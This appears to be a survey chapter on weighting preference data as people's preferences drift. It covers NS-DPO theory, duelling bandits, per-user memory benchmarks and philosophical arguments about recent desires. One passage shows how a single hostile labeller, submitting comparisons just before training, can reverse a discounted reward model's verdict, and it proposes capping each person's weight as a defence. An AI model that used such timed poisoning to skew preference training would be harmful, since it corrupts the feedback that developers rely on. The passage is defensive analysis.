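A developer could instead fit a straight line to support over time. With 20 comparisons a step and all 100 steps weighted equally, the line's error at the newest step is 0.022, lower than with any discount. With two comparisons a step, the error is 0.070, slightly higher than with the best discount. The line also keeps rising or falling at the same rate, so it overshoots if people stop changing their minds.

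### The NS-DPO regret theorem

Son and colleagues give an upper bound on this kind of error for NS-DPO. They analyse a simplified model in which a fixed list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each prompt and answer, and training adjusts only a list of $d$ parameters, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\phi(x,y)^\top \theta\big)$$

For a language model, $\phi$ could be the output of the last hidden layer, with everything before it frozen. The best parameters for people's preferences at step $t$ are $\theta^*_t$. The proof assumes the following:

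- The features and parameters have limited size, and only one set of parameters is best at each step.
- The total drift stays within a variation budget $B$, so that $\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\| \le B$, and the developer knows $B$.
- The reference model's answers vary along every feature, so comparisons between them carry some information about every parameter.
- Every time step brings at least a minimum number of comparisons and no more than a maximum, and the mix of prompts doesn't change.

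The theorem concerns regret, which here means the average reward of the best model at step $T$ minus that of the trained model, both scored by people's preferences at $T$.

The bound has a learning term, for the noise in a limited number of comparisons, and a tracking term, for the drift. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking a record much longer than the memory, it simplifies to

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\sqrt{d\,(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{d}\;B}{T\,(1-\gamma)}}_{\text{tracking}}$$

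The steady-drift example has the same structure. Its random error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, and its bias is the drift per step, $B/T$, times the mean age of the data, about $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

and summarise the result as a regret of order $d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving a bound of this kind takes 16 times as much data. With unchanging preferences the usual rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much is enough. The rate also assumes that $B$ stays fixed as the record gets longer. If preferences keep drifting at the same pace, $B$ grows with the record, and the bound never falls to zero however long the developer collects data.

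#### When drift is near zero

The short form $d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$ is misleading when there is little drift. At $B = 0$ it gives a regret of zero, as if a developer could learn people's preferences perfectly from a few noisy choices. In the full bound, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the tracking term disappears as $B$ approaches zero, but a learning error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ remains. The short form loses that error because it multiplies everything by a power of $B$.

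*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023), whose analysis Son and colleagues adapted, treats total drift below $d/T$ as a separate case. The discount factor is then $1 - 1/T$, and the bound is the ordinary one for fixed preferences. With $d = 8$ and $T = 100$, this applies to any drift below 0.08.

#### A change at the last moment

A more serious problem is that the theorem, as printed, can't be true for every drift within the budget. The budget limits the total drift but not its timing, and Son and colleagues say that preferences may change drastically at any point. Suppose preferences stay fixed until step $T-1$ and then reverse at step $T$. All the training data come from before the reversal, so no method can learn the new preferences, and the regret stays large however much data there is. Yet the theorem's bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

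The problem is a step in the proof that spreads the effect of each change over all $T$ time steps. This works when errors add up over many rounds, because a late change then affects only the last few. But NS-DPO needs to be accurate only at the present step, where a late change does the most harm. The bound is more believable when drift is spread evenly, as in the example where support rises by 0.002 a step.

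For such drift, the theorem's formula may not give the best discount. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives a $1-\gamma$ that varies with $(B/T)^{2/3}$ rather than with the square root of $B/T$. The resulting error shrinks as the cube root of $B/T$, and the formula in the steady-drift example has the same cube root.

#### Using the formula

In the artificial test of NS-DPO, the judge's eight parameters formed four pairs, and each pair turned through a quarter of a circle, so the whole path has length $\sqrt{4} \times \pi/2 = \pi$. With $B = \pi$, $d = 8$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$. That is a good value, but every value tried between 0.5 and 0.97 was good, so the test is only weak evidence for the formula.

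In the steady-drift example, the rise from 40% to 60% moves the score gap between A and B by about 0.8. If this gap is the only parameter, the formula gives $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{0.8/100} \approx 0.91$, close to the best value for 20 comparisons a step. But it also gives 0.91 for two comparisons a step, where 0.95 is better, because the formula does not depend on the number of comparisons in each step.

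The formula also depends on the units of the features. If a developer multiplies every feature in the artificial test by ten, the parameters and $B$ become ten times smaller, and the recommended $\gamma$ changes from 0.94 to 0.98 although the preferences are the same. The theorem therefore shows that $\gamma$ should be closer to 1 when preferences drift more slowly, but it doesn't give a value to use. In the language-model experiments, where $T$ was about 100, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 would match the formula only if $B$ were a quarter of $d$, and Son and colleagues didn't report an estimate of $B$ for those experiments.

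### Drift of unknown size

Nobody knows the variation budget of real users in advance. Researchers have studied whether a learner needs to know it in duelling bandits, a simplified version of learning from comparisons. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks two of $K$ options and sees which one a person prefers. The learner's dynamic regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far the chosen options fall short of the best option at that time.

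In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) have two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. After every round, each option receives a small share of the total weight, so an option that has long been losing can recover quickly when people start to prefer it. With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$ if preferences switch $S$ times. If they change gradually, it is of order $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any pair's preference probability. No algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing the second rate by $T$ gives an average regret per round of order $(KV/T)^{1/3}$. This is again a cube root, which suggests that the $n^{-1/4}$ in the NS-DPO theorem comes from the method of proof.

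These rates hold only when $S$ or $V$ is known. If $S$ is unknown, Saha and Gupta's regret bound rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and nine switches, the bound is about 2,850 instead of 950, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed most of this penalty. Its algorithm drops options that have been losing by too much, but brings them back for trial periods at random times to see whether they have improved. When no good option remains, it starts again. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{ST}$ without needing to know $S$, which here counts only changes in the best option. Suppose option 1 always beats options 2 and 3 with a probability of 55%, while 2 and 3 swap places every round. Older measures count every swap, even though the learner can keep choosing option 1 and lose nothing. A developer would similarly be wrong to discount all feedback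 because people keep changing their minds about two poor answers.

#### When it is impossible

In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) asked whether a learner could also ignore changes in the best option that do little harm. They count a shift as significant only once every option has accumulated substantial regret over some period, because until then at least one option is still safe.

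Finding the safe option can be impossible. Suppose a coin toss before each round decides whether option 1 always beats option 3 or option 3 always beats option 1. Option 2 nearly ties with both, so choosing it every time gives almost no regret. But averaged over the coin tosses, each option in every pair wins half the time. The learner can't distinguish this case from one in which option 1 is safe, and any algorithm has a regret of at least $T/8$ in at least one such case.

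Such cases can't arise if preferences always follow a ranking with two properties. An option's margin over another is its probability of winning minus one half. If option 1 ranks above option 2 and option 2 above option 3, then 1's margin over 3 must be at least as large as either of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. The coin-toss case breaks the second property, because the margins in the near-ties add up to almost nothing but option 1 can beat option 3 every time. When both properties hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm tracks significant shifts at close to the best possible rate without knowing how many there are.

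The Bradley–Terry model has both properties, even when its scores change over time. This is encouraging for preference optimisation because a learner doesn't need to know the size of the drift in advance. But these algorithms choose which options to compare and can try old ones again, which a developer with a fixed set of stored comparisons can't do without paying for new labels.

### Discounting without storing the data

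According to Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, practitioners commonly use weighting rather than windows or restarts because preferences and other conditions often drift gradually. A drawback of some discounting methods is the computation needed to refit the model to the whole weighted record whenever new feedback arrives.

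Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, avoid refitting. Their method keeps only the current parameters and a $d \times d$ matrix that records how much evidence there is about each direction in the feature space. Each round, the method does the following:

1. It multiplies the accumulated evidence in the matrix by $\gamma$.
2. It adjusts the parameters to fit the newest observation, taking small steps in directions with plenty of recent evidence and larger steps elsewhere.
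3. It adds the evidence from the new observation to the matrix and discards the observation.

The memory and computing time per round therefore stay the same however long the record gets. As in Glicko, the estimate doesn't change as the evidence behind it ages, but new evidence can shift it more easily. This method suits a small reward model with a few thousand fixed features, but a full language model has billions of parameters, and a matrix with a row and a column for each would be far too large to store.

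For gradual drift with total length $P$, Lee and Oh prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/4}P^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, leaving out a factor for the shape of the reward function. The bound per round is $d^{3/4}(P/T)^{1/4}$, which falls with $T$ at the same rate as the NS-DPO bound. They state the cases of almost no drift and very large drift separately, and with almost no drift the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. They also point out an error in an earlier proof for a restart method, and nobody has published a corrected version for this setting.

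In simulations with 5,000 rounds, 30 options per round and five features, preferences either rotated steadily through a full circle or reversed once, halfway through. The new method had lower regret than every other method tested in both cases. A restart method that needs no knowledge of the drift did especially badly, and its regret rose almost linearly. However, the restart method's guarantee covers only a fixed set of options, and the options in these simulations changed every round.

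These simulations also show that the best memory length depends on the type of change. In the version with weaker preferences, Lee and Oh's formulas give a discount factor of about 0.989 for the steady rotation and 0.998 for the single reversal. A long memory hurts performance just after the reversal but helps in most other rounds. A developer who trains a single model soon after such a reversal would want a much smaller factor.

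### Choosing the discount factor

Since the formulas need quantities that nobody knows, a developer can choose $\gamma$ by testing how well past data would have predicted later choices:

1. Pick several past dates on which the model could have been trained.
2. For each date, train one model per candidate value of $\gamma$, including 1, using only earlier comparisons.
3. Test each model on comparisons made after that date, over a period as long as the real model will be in use, with all test comparisons at equal weight.
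4. Average the prediction loss over the dates. Among the values that do about equally well, choose the largest, because it keeps the most data.

A random split into training and test data would give the wrong answer, because the test set would include old comparisons, and a model that had learned outdated preferences would score well on those.

To save computing time, the developer can run these tests with a small reward model and then train the language model with only the best two or three values. Testing those values on the language model matters because long training can weaken the effect of the weights, and the small model might not show this.

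The test needs enough later comparisons to detect differences between discount factors. In the steady-drift example with 20 comparisons a step, roughly 300 later comparisons are enough to show that a factor of 0.90 beats equal weights, but telling 0.90 from 0.95 takes about 4,000. Developers with less data can tell whether discounting helps, but can't reliably distinguish between factors this close.

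If the best value differs a lot between training dates, the drift probably wasn't steady, and an average over all dates may suit none of them. A change of annotators or instructions can also look like a change of preference in this test, so the developer should keep both the same throughout, or weight the groups to match.

Choosing a smaller $\gamma$ can't replace retraining. Suppose support for A keeps rising by 0.002 a step and people use the model 50 steps after its last comparison. With 20 comparisons a step, the best $\gamma$ for that moment is about 0.77, but it only reduces the typical error from 0.121 to 0.114. Retraining on new comparisons just before that moment would bring the error back to about 0.03.

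### Topics labelled only long ago

A single discount factor discounts every topic at the same rate. Suppose a developer has collected 100 general comparisons at each of 100 steps, and also bought a single batch of 500 comparisons about tax questions 60 steps ago. With equal weights, the tax comparisons make up 4.8% of the training data. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each tax comparison has a weight of 0.046, and together they make up 1.1% of the total weight.

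The effective sample size within the topic is still 500, because all the tax comparisons have the same weight. A separate model for tax questions would learn the same preferences as before. The loss occurs because one model handles all topics. If recent general comparisons favour short, casual answers, training on them may make the tax answers short and casual too, and the old tax comparisons now have less weight to prevent it.

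Son and colleagues rule out this situation by assuming that every step has enough comparisons and that the mix of prompts never changes. Their proof depends heavily on these assumptions. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 steps of evenly spread data, discounting reduces the information about each feature by a factor of about 5, but the factor could be as high as 169 if all the data about a feature came from the oldest step. Their experiments don't test the problem either. They gave the comparisons in two of the language-model datasets random dates, so no topic appeared only in the oldest data.

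One remedy is to measure a comparison's age from the newest comparison on the same topic instead of from today. The 500 tax comparisons would then keep full weight until someone collected newer ones. This assumes that the old verdicts hold until there is evidence against them, which is reasonable for a topic where people's views rarely change. If views change often, the developer should pay for a small new sample. An estimate from fifty new choices has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall in support for a kind of answer from 80% to 50%.

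#### A separate discount for each topic

Topics may need different discount factors even when preferences about them change at the same speed, because they have different amounts of data. In the steady-drift example, the cases with 20 and two comparisons a step could be a common and a rare topic in the same dataset. A shared factor of 0.90 suits the common topic but gives the rare one a typical error of 0.083, when 0.068 is possible. A shared factor of 0.95 suits the rare topic but raises the common one's error from 0.031 to 0.041.

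Choosing each topic's factor by a separate test is risky because rare topics have too few later comparisons for a reliable result. With 50 topics and a 5% threshold for statistical significance, two or three would seem to need a special factor by chance alone. A safer approach is to estimate one speed of drift for all topics and give topics with less data a longer memory. If a factor of 0.90 suits topics with 20 comparisons a step, 0.95 suits those with two. The developer can make exceptions for topics where a different factor performs clearly better on several test dates.

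### The influence of recent labellers

Discounting older feedback gives more influence to the most recent labellers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and labellers compare the two 20 times at each of 100 steps. In the last five steps, one hostile labeller makes half the comparisons and always chooses B. The table shows the effect under different weighting rules.

| Rule | Weight on the last five steps | Hostile labeller's share | Fitted support for A |
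|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5% | 2.5% | 58.5% |
| 39-step window | 12.8% | 6.4% | 56.2% |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 22.8% | 11.4% | 53.2% |
| Discount, γ = 0.90 | 41.0% | 20.5% | 47.7% |

With a discount factor of 0.90, one labeller who made 50 of the 2,000 comparisons reverses the verdict. The 39-step window gives this labeller just over half the influence that the matching discount factor of 0.95 does. An attacker who knows the training date can do the most damage by submitting comparisons just before it.

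A careless labeller does less harm. If the same person had clicked at random, the fitted support with a factor of 0.90 would have been 58%, still above half. But careless labellers often follow a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer or the one on the left. Showing the two answers in random order corrects for the habit of choosing the left one, but not for the habit of choosing the longer one.

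Having only a few recent labellers can make the estimate less accurate, even if they are all honest. The effective sample size is accurate only if choices are independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike. If each labeller makes all the comparisons for two steps and then leaves, a factor of 0.90 with 20 comparisons a step gives an effective sample size of 380 comparisons, but they come from the equivalent of fewer than ten people. If individual labellers' chances of choosing A typically differ by ten percentage points from the average, this adds an error of about 0.03, as large as all the other error in the steady-drift example. The best discount factor then rises from 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.93. A developer can check for this problem by adding up the weights of each person's comparisons and calculating the effective sample size from those totals, which gives the effective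 number of people.

The simplest protection is to cap each person's share of the total weight. With a cap of 2%, the hostile labeller in the table could move the fitted support for A by little more than one percentage point. Developers can also have a second person judge a sample of the newest comparisons before using them.

Labellers should be checked against other people judging the same answers in the same period, so that a new preference shared by many of them still counts. If preferences have changed, giving less weight to labellers who often disagree with earlier choices would discount the people reporting the change.

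## Following one user's changing preferences

Capping each labeller's share of the weight protects the pooled data, but it also stops the model from following any one person. If one user grows tired of long answers while everyone else still likes them, discounting everyone's old comparisons won't help that user, so a personal assistant has to learn from its user's own history.

One person's history contains few comparisons. If a user compares two answers once a day, a daily discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective sample size of 39 comparisons, and an estimated preference rate near 50% has a standard error of eight percentage points. If 20 people each made one comparison a day, the standard error of their pooled estimate would be under two points. But a single user can also tell the assistant directly that their preference has changed.

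### Four kinds of change

Suppose a user chooses between a long and a short answer once a day. The developer estimates the user's chance of picking the long one, with a discount factor of 0.95 per day. The user's choices might change in four ways:

- The user makes an explicit correction: after always picking long answers, they write "keep your answers short from now on".
- The user's taste shifts gradually, and their chance of picking the long answer falls from 80% to 20% over 60 days.
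- The user has a brief burst of interest, picking long explanations for the two weeks before an exam and short answers at all other times.
- The user's preference depends on context: they pick short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends.

| Kind of change | Moment of the estimate | True chance of picking the long answer | Discounted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | After one new choice | 0% | 95% |
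| Gradual shift | End of the 60 days | 20% | 38% |
| Brief burst | Day after the exam | 0% | 51% |
| Context | Monday morning | 0% | 32% |
| Context | Saturday morning | 100% | 25% |

After the explicit correction, the user would have to pick the short answer 14 times before the estimate fell below half. An assistant should instead apply the request at once, within the limits the user set. A request for shorter work emails doesn't mean the user wants shorter recipes.

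The discount suits the gradual shift best, because the estimate at least moves in the right direction. A factor of 0.80 would reduce the lag to about four points, but the effective sample size would be only nine comparisons and the standard error about 13 points. This trade-off between bias and variance is more severe for one person than for a crowd.

In the exam example, the discounted estimate changes too slowly both before and after the exam. After five days of revision it is only 23%, and two weeks after the exam it is still 25%. A separate short-term preference that expires on the day of the exam would avoid both errors.

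The weekly pattern is the worst case because the estimated probability that the user wants long answers is highest on Monday morning, when they want short answers again, and lowest on Saturday morning, when they want long ones. Discounting faster makes this worse. With a factor of 0.5, the estimate is 76% on Monday and 2% on Saturday. Making the prediction depend on the day of the week fixes this, and also means that feedback from earlier weekends helps predict what the user will want on the next one.

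### How often interests fade

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes of this kind in more than a million social-media events from 200 users over 30 days. It follows 1,554 sustained trajectories, each recording one user's engagement with one category of content.

| Pattern | Share of trajectories | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user kept returning to the category |
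| Diminishing | 13% | Earlier engagement faded |
| Emerging | 8% | Engagement grew into a new focus |
| Bursty | 1% | Engagement rose briefly |

Discounting all older events helps mainly with the 21% of trajectories that faded or emerged, where recent events are the better guide. In reinforced trajectories, old and new events show the same preference, so discounting the old events only discards evidence.

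Discounting older feedback does little harm to interests the user shows every day, but it can distort rarer ones. Suppose someone watches football clips daily and a chess video once a month, and neither interest changes. If the weight of each piece of feedback falls by 5% a day, chess makes up 6% of the total weight just after a chess video and about 1% just before the next. A system using these weights would wrongly lower its estimate of the user's interest in chess every month.

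Weighting all feedback equally would also be a problem, because the system would keep recommending interests that have faded. It is better to discount each interest separately, and only after the user has passed up chances to return to it.

The percentages are a rough guide at best. Thirty days is too short to reveal seasonal tastes or changes over years. The analysis covers only sustained trajectories, so it probably undercounts brief bursts. The 200 users are also artificial. To protect privacy, Meta pooled the records of people with similar interests, about ten per pool, and drew the users from these pools. An interest that seems to fade in one user may therefore reflect the combined behaviour of several people.

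### What clicks show

Only about 5% of the signals in these records are explicit, such as likes, saves and comments. The rest are implicit, such as watching a video to the end or scrolling past it, and skips alone make up nearly 64% of all events. A skip may mean dislike, but the person may also have been busy or distracted.

Jiang and colleagues infer a dislike only when a user skips many similar items within a short time. For positive interests, an explicit action counts for one point and an implicit one for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit actions or 50 points from implicit ones, which would take 100 implicit actions. A short-term interest needs only three points, because it has less time to build up evidence.

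Even a reliable click shows only that a person engaged with a topic, out of those the system showed them, whereas a comparison shows which answer they prefer. Someone who has finished renovating a kitchen may stop reading about kitchens but still prefer the same answer to any question about one.

Changes in what someone buys also don't necessarily show that their preferences have changed. In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) studied Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewellery, and found that 92% of the items a typical user reviewed in a month were new to that user. Bae takes this as a sign that preferences change constantly. But few people buy the same camera twice, and someone who buys a camera in March and shoes in April may have the same tastes in both months.

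Several people may also share an account. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives reasons why film ratings vary over time, including the day of the week, the season and a change in who is using the account. Discounting older feedback treats all of these as changes in taste.

### When the user states the change

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well current systems keep up with such changes. In one task, users told their feed's assistant to show more or less of a topic, and the researchers checked whether it still ranked posts accordingly up to a week later. Eight combinations of model and memory method scored 73 to 78 out of 100. When the systems had to rank posts before and after a short-lived interest ended, they scored 45 to 60. The two tasks used different posts, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much an explicit instruction helps.

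A chatbot task tested whether systems stopped using an expired interest, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 did best when it answered from a written summary of the user it had updated over time, but it still relied on the outdated interest in about 26% of cases. The rate was 51% with Mem0, a product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question. This method can retrieve a fact about a cruise after the cruise is over, because the fact still matches a question about holidays.

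### When the user mentions only a life event

People often don't announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 360 artificial users, each with six months of conversations. A life event changes what the user prefers. The user tells the assistant about the event but not about the new preference, although some later conversations reflect it.

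In one history, a restaurant owner going through a breakup in September likes to be encouraged with stories. By late November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate. The model must choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and a story of the kind she used to like.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and in 59% of them the preference has changed. The researchers kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history. Models that rely on what most people would want therefore do badly, and ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. The table shows some of the results.

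| Model | All questions | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% |

All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but the average gap was less than three points. When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong answers. Models therefore tend to stick to old preferences, but most of their errors have another cause, since they also fail on preferences that never changed.

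#### What one sentence adds

Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions about changed preferences. They first gave the models the full history, and then only the conversations relevant to the preference. Finally, they added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
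| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history can't be the main problem for these two models. They had trouble working out what the event implied. People seem to find this easier. On a sample of 60 questions, the majority of three annotators inferred the intended new preference 87% of the time, though they saw the old preference and the conversation about the event side by side and did not have to choose between full replies.

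An assistant that notices a major event could therefore ask whether the user still wants the same kind of answer. The benchmark doesn't test this, but the gain from a single sentence suggests that the user's reply would help.

#### Keeping only recent messages

The researchers also tried the nearest equivalent of a short sliding window, giving the models only the ten most recent turns of conversation. On the changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to 42.8%, and the four other models in this test also did worse. Searching the history for relevant turns didn't solve the problem. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, fewer than the 22.1% that a random selection of the same size would find. The question and that conversation can have few words in common, as with a request for encouragement and a message about a fire.

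#### How often life events change real preferences

To decide how often the simulated preferences should change, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each person named an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

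This is rare direct evidence on how individuals' preferences change over a few weeks, but it doesn't show that the events caused the changes. The studies of repeated moral judgements found that people often answer the same question differently within days. The data also include plans that people cancelled or postponed. If ratings changed as much after those as after events that took place, the events themselves would explain little. The preferences concerned matters such as food, planning and risk, not chatbot answers, and 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

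### Preferences that change more than once

A user's preference may change several times and partly return to what it was. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes hard hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and takes light trail walks after recovering. Its test has 505 four-option multiple-choice questions about ten long simulated histories. Eight models using a standard memory system scored between 40% and 52%, compared with 25% for guessing.

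In this test, questions about how a preference had developed were no harder than questions that required applying a single known preference to a new situation. One setup, which scored 40.5% overall, scored 46.6% on the first type and 46.2% on the second. It scored only 29.5% on questions in which two preferences conflicted. Part of the reason changes didn't add difficulty may be that the simulated user's behaviour after each change reveals the new preference. In *HorizonBench*, the life event is often the only clue.

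Xu and colleagues then added EvoMem, which keeps a log of changes to the assistant's memory. Whenever the memory system revises an entry, EvoMem stores the old version, the new one, the reason and the evidence. For the injured hiker, the assistant could then see that the user used to enjoy hiking but now avoids it.

The log raised average accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy on questions about how a preference had developed rose from 46.6% to 51.7%, only six or seven more correct answers. Accuracy on questions about conflicting preferences fell slightly, since a fuller record doesn't show which of two preferences matters more.

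### Koren's model of film ratings

Recommender systems faced the same problem much earlier. They commonly handled changing tastes by keeping only a user's latest ratings or giving them more weight. In 2009 Yehuda Koren was on the team leading the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) reports that Koren found the common approach ineffective on the Netflix data, and that predictions improved as he reduced the weight of older ratings less sharply. Discarding old ratings or giving them less weight lost too much information about each user.

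Koren's alternative was to keep all the ratings and put time into the model itself. A basic version describes user $i$'s rating of film $j$ at time $t$ as

$$r_{ij}(t) = \mu + \alpha_i(t) + \beta_j(t) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $\alpha_i(t)$ measures how generous the user is at that time, $\beta_j(t)$ measures how well people rate the film at that time, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The film's part matters because, according to Communications of the ACM, a typical film's ratings rise as its DVD gets older. The user's part can be divided into lasting and passing effects:

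$$\alpha_i(t) = a_i + d_i(t) + s_{i,t}$$

The number $a_i$ is the user's lasting level, $d_i(t)$ is a slow shift away from it, and $s_{i,t}$ is an effect that applies to one day only.

Suppose a user has rated 90 films, averaging 3.5 stars, then rates ten more on one bad evening, averaging 2.5. If each rating has 0.95 times the weight of the next, that evening carries 40% of the weight and the estimate drops to 3.1. A model that includes both a slow shift in the user's ratings and a separate effect for each day can attribute most of the drop to that evening and still predict about 3.5 for the next day. If the low ratings continue, the model increasingly attributes them to the slow shift.

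Only part of this carries over to preference optimisation. When one person compares two answers at the same moment, $\mu$ and $\alpha_i(t)$ are the same for both and cancel, just as a stricter standard cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Changes in the user's taste for particular kinds of answer do not cancel. Koren modelled these too, with taste parameters for each user that vary over time, but a developer would need enough comparisons from each user to estimate them.

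#### Does later work agree?

Later studies support parts of Koren's approach, but none discussed here repeats the direct test of decay against no decay. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) also gave each user taste parameters that change over time. Most of its improvement came from users whose tastes were drifting at the time of prediction, which is a reason not to apply one rule to everyone. The Amazon experiments of Liu and colleagues also support keeping old data.

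Bae's results are less encouraging for elaborate models of changing preferences. MEMOIR summarises each month of a user's history, then combines a recency-weighted average of the summaries with the latest direction of change and a forecast of the next month. It scored 0.0643 on the main measure of ranking quality, against 0.0641 for a rival without monthly summaries. Removing the division into months lowered the score by only 1.6%, and removing the part that rewards a consistent direction of change made almost no difference. Bae also warns that this part may harm predictions for people whose tastes shift back and forth with the seasons.

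### Training or memory

Most of the systems in this section change the information about the user in the language model's input. They leave the language model itself unchanged and don't train any other model on the user's preferences.

| System | How it takes account of change | Does it weight the training loss by age? |
|---|---|---|
| NS-DPO | Trains the language model on discounted comparisons | Yes |
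| Systems tested in *PersonaMem-v3* | Read the history, search it, or update a memory | No |
| Systems tested in *HorizonBench* | Read the history, search it, or update a memory | No |
| EvoMem | Updates a memory and keeps a log of revisions | No |
| Koren's model | Trains on dated ratings, with time built into the model | No |
| MEMOIR | Trains on purchases, using a recency-weighted summary of each user | No |

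The low scores in the memory tests are therefore no evidence against NS-DPO, but Son and colleagues didn't test it on individual users either.

For a single user, memory has practical advantages over training. An assistant can apply a correction in its next answer, record that it covers only work emails, for example, and delete it if the user changes their mind. Training on the same correction would either affect everyone who uses the model or require separate parameters for that user. A developer can therefore use recency weights for changes that many users share and keep personal changes in memory, each with a date, a context and, if the user gives one, an end date.

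## When the latest preference should count for more

Recency weights and dated memories both let a newer preference replace an older one, which is usually what people want. But suppose a user tells an assistant in January never to help with betting, then asks for betting tips late one night in June. An assistant that follows the newest instruction would supply the tips. Whether it should depends on why later preferences deserve more weight.

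### The argument for recency

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The authority premise: a system should serve what people prefer now.
- The evidence premise: people's latest choices are the best evidence of what they prefer now.
- The conclusion: later choices should weigh more than earlier ones.

Held-out comparisons can test the evidence premise, which is factual, but not the authority premise, which is moral. A developer who knew exactly what a user wanted last year and wants today would still need a reason to put today's wants first.

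The premises also support less than the conclusion suggests, since they justify discounting old choices only as far as preferences have changed.

### Desires people have lost

The authority premise is attractive because acting on a desire one no longer has seems odd. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes how, between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost that desire. He did lose it, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. If strong, lasting desires gave people reasons regardless of when they had them, he would now have a strong reason to write poems, and he thinks most people would find that hard to believe.

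The case for ignoring a past desire is stronger when the person has changed their mind about what is worth wanting, because the desire depended on a judgement they now reject. If a user once liked being told that every essay they wrote was brilliant but has since decided that such praise is useless, their earlier preference gives a developer no reason to bring the praise back.

Parfit makes an exception for changes that people regard as corruption. He remarks that many poets choose worse poems in each new edition of their selected works. Somebody who thought their judgement was declining in this way should trust their earlier values more. So a value doesn't deserve priority just because it is recent. People give priority to their present values because they now believe those values are right. A developer acting for a user may not share that belief, and can easily think the user's earlier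 view was wiser.

The authority premise therefore needs another basis when one party acts for another. Parfit mentions that overriding someone's present desires for their own good may be wrong because it infringes their autonomy. He separates this from the question of what is best for the person, where every part of their life should have equal weight. A developer who accepts this would follow people's present preferences out of respect for their autonomy, not because doing so always makes their lives go best. But respect for autonomy covers only a person's own affairs, so it gives no reason to follow their preferences about how to treat somebody else.

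If past desires count for nothing simply because nobody has them now, the same reasoning rules out next year's desires. Parfit raises this problem for theories of self-interest that ignore lost desires but still require people to plan for future ones. Similarly, a developer who trains a model today for people to use next year needs a reason to care about next year's preferences that doesn't also apply to last year's.

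### Judging a life while leading it

One possible reason to give the latest preference more weight comes from cases where a choice changes the preferences by which people later judge it. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what someone should do if marrying would make them prefer to be single and staying single would make them prefer to be married. He answers that a person's feelings about a life count only while they are leading it.

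Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents such cases with numbers, positive when the person favours a life and negative when they dislike it. Applied to marriage, one of his examples looks like this:

| Person's situation | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

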